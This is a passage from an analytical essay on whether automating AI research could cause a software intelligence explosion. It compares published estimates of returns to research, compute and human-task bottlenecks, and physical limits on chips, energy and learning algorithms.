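Duplication brings these outcomes closer together. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine it with a penalty for having no extra computing power for experiments. Their median values give labour an exponent of 0.3. Replacing *λ* with 0.3 in the formula for *p* gives a thousandfold rise in 6.5 years at *r* = 2, 8.6 years at *r* = 1.2 and 12.2 years at *r* = 0.83. Whether growth speeds up or slows down still depends on *r*, but the smaller exponent on labour makes the change more gradual.

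### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody can observe fully automated AI research yet, so estimates of *r* come from the work of human researchers. If the number of researchers has grown at a steady rate for long enough, Jones's equation implies that technology grows at *r* times that rate. This gives

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}$$

In Tadepalli's central figures, AI efficiency doubles about every 9.0 months and staff at leading AI companies doubles about every 9.7 months. Dividing the staff doubling time by the efficiency doubling time gives his estimate of 1.07, which means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Growth would slow if that factor were below 2.

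Eth and Davidson use *r* to assess whether software progress could keep accelerating if the amount of hardware stopped growing once AI could do all AI research. They compare how fast software has improved in several fields with how fast research effort has grown, and get values of *r* between 1 and 4. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), study chess programs and find a value below 1.

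In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) count published papers to measure research effort, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. They combine these counts with estimates of how fast software has improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. Davidson and Houlden start from an earlier estimate for computer vision and adjust it for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion.

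Tadepalli collected all of these estimates except the one for reinforcement learning. The last column again assumes that *λ* is 1, *r* stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of *r* | Range | Time to a thousandfold rise at the central value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 20.6 years |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 | 2.5–10 years across the range |
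| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Tadepalli | AI running costs, training costs and staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 years |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1, and the other ranges include values with very different implications for the singularity hypothesis. In Davidson and Houlden's range, a thousandfold rise takes two and a half years at the upper end of 3.6 and about 18,000 years at the lower end of 0.4.

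The ranges aren't strictly comparable either. Ho and Whitfill report 90% intervals from a statistical model, while Davidson and Houlden give a range from one third of their best guess to three times it.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is over whose research to count. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since it released ChatGPT in late 2022, and headcount at AI laboratories grows by roughly 140% a year, according to Epoch's data. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using this slower growth with Tadepalli's efficiency figure would raise *r* from 1.07 to about 4.4.

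Neither choice is clearly right, because ideas move between organisations and between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature of language models that came from computer vision. Counting only papers about language leaves out the work that produced residual connections. Academic research is also left out if only OpenAI's staff are counted. They think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. But including every computer vision paper would also be wrong, because many have nothing to do with language models.

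Recent hiring could also make *r* look too low, because the formula holds only after both growth rates have been steady for some time. If a company starts hiring faster, research input grows faster at once, but efficiency takes time to respond. The measurement periods also differ, since Tadepalli measures staff growth since late 2022, but his main estimate of efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

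The efficiency figures are even less certain. Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives half the weight to the first. The table shows the value of *r* that each estimate would give on its own, assuming the same growth in staff.

| What researchers measured | Time for efficiency to double | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 7 months | 1.36 |
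| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed level | 8.4 months | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to classify images equally well | 9 months | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | about 8 years | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI models with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the gain that was independent of scale was only 2.6-fold.

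This matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed. If algorithms improved in the past largely because developers kept moving to larger training runs, some of that progress would not continue without more chips. But *r* = 0.10 is surely too pessimistic for leading AI companies, because it leaves out the gains from innovations that work well at the large scale those companies already use.

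Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and several other differences between past research and a future intelligence explosion. Their adjustments show how much estimating *r* depends on judgement.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
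| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system has improved in some equally useful way. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two such doublings, so the step for capability doubles *r*. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

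OpenAI found that the efficiency of image classifiers doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, compared with Epoch's figure of 9 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply *r* by 9/16 to adjust for new scales of hardware.

Leaving out the two steps that raise *r* and keeping the others in proportion would lower the estimate from 1.2 to about 0.4. This case for acceleration therefore depends on treating better AI researchers as equivalent to more AI researchers. That is reasonable, since capability surely matters in research, but any figure for how many extra researchers a given improvement is worth is largely guesswork.

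Ho and Whitfill also estimate *r* with computing power as a research input alongside staff. With OpenAI's growth in both since 2022 and efficiency growth of about 1.1 log points a year (a threefold rise), their formula gives an *r* of about 0.96. They warn that if experiments need computing power and its supply stops growing, all their estimates should fall by a further factor of three, which would put them all below 1. Whether that correction is right depends on how well extra AI labour can substitute for experiments.

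### Whether returns hold up over a thousandfold rise

Even a perfect estimate of *r* from past research would be local evidence, because it would average over levels of efficiency that AI has already passed. That range is not small, though. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms made it 700 times as easy to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, between 2019 and 2026. That is more than nine doublings, almost as many as in a thousandfold rise. This record deserves more weight than a comparison at a single moment, such as Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person.

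But these doublings happened while computing power and research staff also grew quickly, and the next ones could be harder. Suppose *λ* is 1, the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 1.2 for the first six doublings. The remaining four doublings needed for a thousandfold rise take 1.7 years if *r* stays at 1.2, but almost 17 years if it drops to 0.5.

Returns could also improve. Cunningham and colleagues allow the strength of each link in the feedback loop to change, and roughly estimate the strength of the current loop, in which people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. A one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual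 gain has been about 9% since coding agents launched, but Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it has recently been rising.

By this rough calculation, the current speed-up from AI is not yet enough to sustain itself. This is compatible with estimates of *r* above 1, because those estimates are for a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9% is for a loop that still depends on people.

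Jones's equation may also fail in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed it for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research effort could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries have to come before others.

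The equation also assumes that more researchers can make up for less able ones. Tadepalli objects that, if this were right, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore adds a separate condition on how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people can now do. Ho and Whitfill note that modelling intelligence directly might not strengthen the case for an explosion. Each gain in intelligence might be very valuable for research, which would raise *r*, but intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

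### How much growth Davidson and Houlden expect

Most models hold *r* constant, which amounts to assuming the persistence claim whenever *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden instead let *r* fall as software improves. They choose a ceiling for software and subtract the same amount from *r* after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling.

Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away. Each doubling lowers *r* by 0.03, so *r* falls below 1 after the seventh. With their median exponent of 0.3 on labour, software progress at that point is only about 15% faster than when the explosion began. After about 14 doublings, it has slowed to roughly its original pace. In this example, growth hardly accelerates but stays fast through a more than 10,000-fold increase.

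This should encourage a defender, but the steady decline in *r* is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that it could be too aggressive or too conservative. Returns might hold up almost to the ceiling, or collapse after a few doublings while the ceiling is still far away.

They begin their simulation when AI can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold at the start. They estimate that this would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

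Davidson and Houlden base this estimate partly on the answers of five AI researchers. Their answers imply a speed-up of about tenfold when they were asked directly, and 28-fold when they were asked about its sources separately. A simple calculation from the economic model gives a 15-fold speed-up, the product of two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and share limited computing power. Having each researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, since faster thinking doesn't add duplication. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower median partly to be conservative.

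They then repeatedly draw values for the initial speed-up, the distance to the ceiling, the exponent on labour and *r*, and count how often software progress reaches various totals. A "year of progress" in the table means how much AI improved in a typical recent year from better software and more computing power combined.

| Total progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
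| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The forecast of three years' progress in one year depends more on the initial speed-up than on later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress from software alone requires six years of software progress. An eightfold speed-up achieves that within a year, even without further acceleration. Ten years of total progress in one year would require software to advance 20 times as fast as before on average, which usually requires both a distant ceiling and high returns that last through many doublings.

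Davidson and Houlden place themselves between people who doubt that a software intelligence explosion will happen at all and people who expect an extremely fast one. They report that Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that such an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives roughly a 20% probability to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They think AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year unless developers make a major change in how they build it.

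The simulation also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that nobody pauses to check whether the new AI systems are safe and that recent relationships between effective compute and capability continue. It holds computing power constant, which makes the forecast too low if companies keep adding chips. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson agreed that the distance to the ceiling is much more uncertain than the simulation allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

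These totals may sound larger than they are. In their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months while people have been in charge of the research, which is a thousandfold rise every two and a half years.

They equate six years of progress with a millionfold rise in effective compute. Using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that this could take a company from 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

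## Whether compute, experiments or human work would slow the process

Even thirty million AI researchers would have to wait for an experiment that needs more chips than their company owns, or for a decision that only a person can make. Inputs and tasks like these are bottlenecks, which limit the whole process because nobody can speed them up.

Thorstad takes the basic argument from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Suppose a process takes ten hours, and AI makes nine hours of the work instant but does not speed up the remaining hour. The process now takes one hour, so it is ten times faster, but further improvements to the work AI has already made instant would not shorten it.

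Thorstad expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Algorithms that researchers have studied for decades may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware depends on mining, factory construction and power supply, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The arithmetic is correct, but the limit on the speedup depends on how much work is left over. If AI also eliminated half of the tenth hour, the limit would rise from 10 to 20, and a limit of 1,000 requires AI to eliminate 99.9% of the original work. The argument also assumes that doing more of something else can't replace the remaining step. In research it sometimes can. For example, a team with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run.

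### How far a plentiful input can replace a scarce one

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If the price of a scarce input rises by 1% relative to a plentiful one, firms that minimise their costs raise the ratio of the plentiful input to the scarce one by *σ* percent. When *σ* is 0, the two only work in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. When *σ* is between 0 and 1, more of the plentiful input raises output, but only up to a ceiling if the scarce input stays fixed. When *σ* is 1 or above, output can keep growing without a ceiling even if the scarce input stays fixed.

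Tadepalli applies this to AI research. In his model, research consists of many tasks, AI can do a share *α* of them, and *σ* describes how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. He assumes that *σ* is below 1. If AI labour becomes unlimited, people do best to leave the automated tasks entirely and concentrate on the rest. Research capacity then approaches, but never exceeds,

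$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the same people could do without AI.

With 90% of tasks automated, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. If *σ* is 0, research can go no faster than these tasks, so the limit is 10, as in the original argument. If *σ* is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the remaining shortage and raises the limit by a further factor of about 37.

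| Share of tasks automated | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 | *σ* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 1.2 million |

Published models of AI and economic growth use values of *σ* from 0.5 to 0.67, based on how capital and labour replace each other in the whole economy. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated *σ* for the tasks of AI research. At 90% automation, changing *σ* from 0.5 to 0.67 changes the limit elevenfold.

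Reaching the limit also takes a very large amount of AI labour. With 90% automation and *σ* at 0.61, having 100 times as much AI labour as human labour raises research capacity to about 68 times what people could achieve alone. Having 1,000 times as much raises it to about 200 times.

Automation still seems far from complete. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If *α* were 0.26 and *σ* were 0.61, the limit would be only about 2.2. The 26% figure probably understates AI's contribution, since AI also speeds up work that people supervise closely.

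A fixed limit on research capacity can still allow one rapid thousandfold rise in AI efficiency. Suppose people alone would take a year to double efficiency, nobody duplicates anyone's work, and *r*, the returns to research, is 1.07. If research ran at ten times the human level from the start, efficiency would take about 70 years to rise a thousandfold. At 370 times the human level, it would take less than two years. But the next thousandfold rise at that level would take about 1,200 years, because discoveries would keep getting harder while research capacity stayed the same. For growth to stay fast beyond the first few orders of magnitude, the share of tasks that only people can do has to keep shrinking.

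### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation, with *λ* for duplication of effort and *β* for the growing difficulty of research, but replaces the number of researchers with research capacity, *R*. Better technology, *A*, raises *R* in two ways. It lets the same chips supply more AI labour, in proportion to *A^η*. It also lets AI take over more tasks, so the human-only share shrinks as *A^−μ*. That smaller share raises the limit on *R* in proportion to *A^(μ/(1−σ))*.

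Neither improvement can sustain an explosion by itself. If AI only became cheaper, the supply of AI labour would grow without limit, but research would have to wait for the human-only tasks. If AI only took over more tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour would have to cover more and more work. In the long run, *R* therefore grows at the slower of the two rates, and growth accelerates only if both of these returns are above 1:

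$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}, \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

The efficiency returns, *r_E*, are the returns to research applied to the cost of running AI. They measure how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability returns, *r_C*, measure how many times the limit set by human work doubles for the same doubling of research.

In this model, only humans can do some of the research at every level of technology, but growth can still accelerate if the human-only part shrinks fast enough. This is an important reply to the bottleneck argument, which seems to require defenders of a singularity to show that AI can do everything.

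### From the length of tasks to the share of work

To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so he uses how long tasks take a skilled human instead. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, here 50%. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

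To estimate how much work consists of longer tasks, he then assumes that task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than *T* is proportional to *T^−k*. METR's timed tasks give *k* = 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. Software progress alone would therefore have shrunk the human-only share by about 69% a year. Comparing this with the growth in research staff, and allowing for *σ*, gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are 1.07, which is much closer to the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

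Tadepalli also drew random values for his six uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so the cost of running AI is more likely to be the obstacle than the tasks AI can't do.

The main estimate of 3.45 is well above 1, but it is sensitive to *σ* and *k*. The ranges for both lie mostly below the main values, so capability returns are only 2.01 in the median draw. Setting *σ* to 0 lowers the main estimate to about 1.35. Using *k* = 0.52, which Tadepalli gets when he fits the distribution to all tasks over one hour instead of four, lowers it to about 1.4. With both changes, it falls to 0.54 and the condition fails.

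Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that meet both conditions when sampling from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, much of which is poor. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth, so weighting his four efficiency estimates differently could change the result greatly. The 49% also doesn't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong.

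The model omits two possibilities that would make an explosion more likely. The first is that AI takes over every task. The capability condition would then no longer matter, leaving the efficiency condition, which 56% of draws meet. The second is that AI chooses research directions better than any person, which the model counts only as greater efficiency on that task. The model's largest omission, computing power for experiments, would make an explosion less likely.

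### How far the task data reach

The random draws vary the inputs but keep the form of the equations. The exponents *η*, *μ*, *λ* and *β* don't change as AI advances, so a condition that holds at today's level of AI also holds at every later level.

The Pareto distribution extends the estimate of *k* far beyond the data. Tadepalli fits it to the 15 timed tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR's collection has 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. In the timed sample, tasks over four hours make up 74% of the working time, so the fitted formula implies the following time horizons.

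| Human-only share of work | Time horizon needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 hours |
| 1% | 107 hours |
| 0.1% | 620 hours |

The data therefore end at about 90% automation. Everything after that, including the progress from 99% to 99.9% that a long explosion would need, comes from the formula. If AI research contains many projects that take months, the human-only share could shrink much more slowly than the formula predicts.

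METR's tasks also differ from ordinary research in that they have a clear scope, can be scored by a program, and need little outside context. The length of these tasks may not reflect what makes other work hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI's lack of "taste" as one reason people might remain a bottleneck, and judging which project is worth pursuing could be a short task that AI still does badly. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

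*GDPval*, a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, provides some support for Tadepalli's value of *k*. It gives 1.34, although the method differs slightly and the tasks have little to do with AI research. Its longest task takes 605 hours, so long tasks in other fields may be about as rare as his formula assumes.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how well research labour can replace computing power for experiments. They use 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

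They work out *σ* from the companies' spending decisions. Let *K* be a company's computing power for research, *H* its staff, *w* their wage and *q* the price of computing power. If the company minimises its costs, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{q}$$

Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gives a *σ* of 2.58, so when researchers become twice as expensive relative to computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per researcher. If that is correct, computing power and researchers can easily substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion that was otherwise possible.

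But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of full-size experiments a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even as each unit of computing power became cheaper. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If *σ* is 0, labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

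The two results have opposite implications. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, and so does the number of full-size experiments. Better algorithms don't change that number, because they make the experiments and the leading models more efficient by the same proportion. If *σ* is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Growth could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

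Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. The first drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and its margin of error then includes values below 1. It drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while the original estimate is above it.

The second estimate stays near or below 0 in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but it has a more basic weakness. They had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant. It also means that the second regression uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so accounting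 for 98% of the variation gives little reason to trust the result.

Whitfill and Wu see some merit in each version. The data for the first are better. But taking the size of training runs into account completely changes the first version's estimate, which shouldn't happen if that version is right.

The most promising reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. A company that has a third as much computing power for research as for training has enough for only a third of a full-size experiment, but it can run 333 experiments at a thousandth of the size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones and could get better at it. They also suggest that researchers could turn to methods that need less computing power or no experiments at all. But they acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever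 larger scales, and they call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed.

Small experiments can sustain an explosion only if their useful size keeps shrinking, because a fixed supply of chips can run only so many experiments of a given size. Suppose *σ* is 0, and each doubling of AI efficiency lets researchers learn as much from experiments 30% smaller, so the same chips can run about 1.4 times as many. Research effort then doubles once for every two doublings of efficiency. Without duplication, growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2, which is higher than every central estimate in Tadepalli's collection. If the useful size halved each time instead, *r* would again need only to be above 1.

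Lack of data could limit progress in some fields and not others. AI agents can test a change to an AI system and quickly see whether it worked, so AI research can produce much of its own data. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. The self-improvement loop could therefore accelerate without an equal rise in general intelligence.

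### Whether chips and economic growth would remove the bottleneck

Computing power could grow, because the chip technology and chip production loops would add to it, and income from AI could pay for both.

In an ordinary economy, reinvested income can buy more machines but not more people, and each extra machine adds less when there are too few people to use it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that this limit would disappear if AI could flexibly replace human labour, because income could then buy AI workers as well as machines. Doubling both would roughly double output, and better technology would raise it further. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the condition in terms of money, arguing that growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

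*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research helps others. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

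This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, a condition much like Tadepalli's but extended to more of the economy. Chan and colleagues regard the result as indirect evidence because nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. A simulation that reaches infinity must also extend its trends through levels of technology that nobody has observed.

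Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for chip technology and about 80% for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but they favour the two feedback loops that add computing power over the software loop, which does not. The chip loops are also slower, so a defender who relies on them can better answer the bottleneck argument but has a weaker case that the rise will be quick.

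More chips might not provide more full-size experiments. If a company doubles both its computing power for research and the size of its training runs, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before. The larger training runs should produce better models, but to relieve a shortage of full-size experiments, the company would have to increase its research computing power faster than the size of its training runs.

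## How much room for improvement remains

Falling returns and scarce chips slow growth, but only a limit on capability ends it. In Jones's equation, technology never stops improving even though research keeps getting harder, because the equation sets no maximum level of technology. Ord regards this as a by-product of the equation's simplicity and notes that more flexible equations easily produce a maximum.

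Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that AI has a ceiling, so the useful question is how far away it is. A ceiling one order of magnitude above the starting level rules out a thousandfold rise, however good the returns to research are, while a ceiling five orders above it leaves room for a thousandfold rise and a further hundredfold after that.

A ceiling can also slow growth on the way up. The table uses the rule from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which *r* declines steadily to zero at the ceiling. It assumes *r* starts at 1.2, the exponent on labour is 0.3 and the first doubling takes a month.

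| Distance to the ceiling | First thousandfold rise | Next thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | never | never |
| 5 orders | 10 months | never |
| 8 orders | 9 months | 21 months |
| 11 orders | 9 months | 12 months |

Moving the ceiling from 5 to 11 orders of magnitude away hardly changes the first thousandfold rise, but it makes a second one possible. If returns do decline this gradually, the exact position of a distant ceiling matters little to a defender who needs only three orders of magnitude.

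### Energy per computation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where *T* is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to calculate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. They allow a little more for intermediate steps and round to 10, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, a factor of three million (6.5 orders of magnitude) below that maximum.

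The bound on erasure is well established, but the figure of 10 erasures per operation is a rough guess and probably too low for ordinary circuits. The usual way to multiply two 8-bit numbers starts by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, and this step alone creates 64 intermediate results. If a chip erased 1,000 bits per operation, the gap would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude, still enough for a thousandfold rise. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

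### Silicon and the end of Moore's law

Nobody knows how to build a chip that comes close to Landauer's limit. For today's type of chip, Davidson and colleagues use Epoch's estimate that energy efficiency can improve about 200-fold. That is 2.3 orders of magnitude, or between seven and eight doublings, so better silicon chips can't produce a thousandfold rise by themselves. The rest would have to come from a replacement for silicon, from software, or from more chips.

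Thorstad also expects it to get harder to fit more transistors into a circuit. Packing more of them into the same area takes more energy, and a circuit can carry only so much before it overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and at that size quantum effects begin to interfere. According to Thorstad, many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

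He concludes from this that any way of improving AI will eventually run into scarce resources and physical laws that are hard to get around. People may find new methods, but growth will probably slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards too.

The lesson is sound for transistors. If a transistor ten atoms wide shrank to a single atom, a flat chip could hold about a hundred times as many, which is again only two orders of magnitude. But growth that "eventually" stops could stop after one more order of magnitude or after ten, and the singularity hypothesis can be true in the second case. As Ord notes, a distant plateau needn't slow the early part of the rise. The end of Moore's law should worry people who answer the bottleneck argument by pointing to better chips, but it matters very little to a software intelligence explosion, which assumes a fixed stock of chips.

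### Energy and materials on Earth

More chips need more electricity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when they wrote, and suppose this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

These figures are more reliable than most in this debate because sunlight and electricity use are easy to measure. But the 3,000-fold increase is a physical maximum. Achieving it would take a large share of all the sunlight that reaches the ground, and people want some of that for crops. The estimate also covers only energy, not the materials in chips, factories and solar panels, any of which could run short first.

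A thousandfold rise in computing power wouldn't require a new source of energy. If chips reached the limit of the silicon paradigm and AI's share of electricity rose a hundredfold, total computing power would increase by a factor of 20,000. AI would then use 10–30% of the world's electricity, which would be at least as much a political problem as a physical one.

Space offers far more room for growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate that capturing all the Sun's energy would add another nine orders of magnitude. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, and that a civilisation spreading at constant speed would control a volume proportional to the cube of its travel time. After a thousand years of travel, it would need another 9,000 years to increase its resources a thousandfold, so expansion on that scale cannot help make an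 explosion quick.

### The best possible software

Estimates of how much learning algorithms can improve start from the human brain, because no law of physics gives the best possible algorithm. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Becoming an expert then takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that the first AI system able to automate all AI research will need 10²⁸ operations of training, which would make it about 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

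They then ask how far the brain itself is from the best possible learner, and list seven ways to improve on it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a learner of a given size | 10–100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to AI research | 3–10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100 times |
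| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3–10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30 times |
| Sharing information directly instead of through language | 3–10 times |

Multiplied together, these come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden find the top of that range extreme and suspect they have counted some gains twice, so they lower the top to 10. Adding the gap between AI and people gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In their earlier note, Davidson and colleagues used the same method but started from a model trained with 10²⁹ operations, and estimated 9 to 17 orders of magnitude.

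The table's figures for gains over the brain are informed guesses. In the online discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, Davidson said he interviewed various people about how learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess how much each improvement would bring, and had others review the results.

### Testing the comparison with the brain

The gap between AI and human learning is the best-supported part of the estimate, because human brains already reach expert level with about 10²⁴ operations, if that figure is right. The gap would shrink from 4 orders of magnitude to 2 if the brain performs a hundred times as many operations, and grow to 6 if it performs a hundred times fewer.

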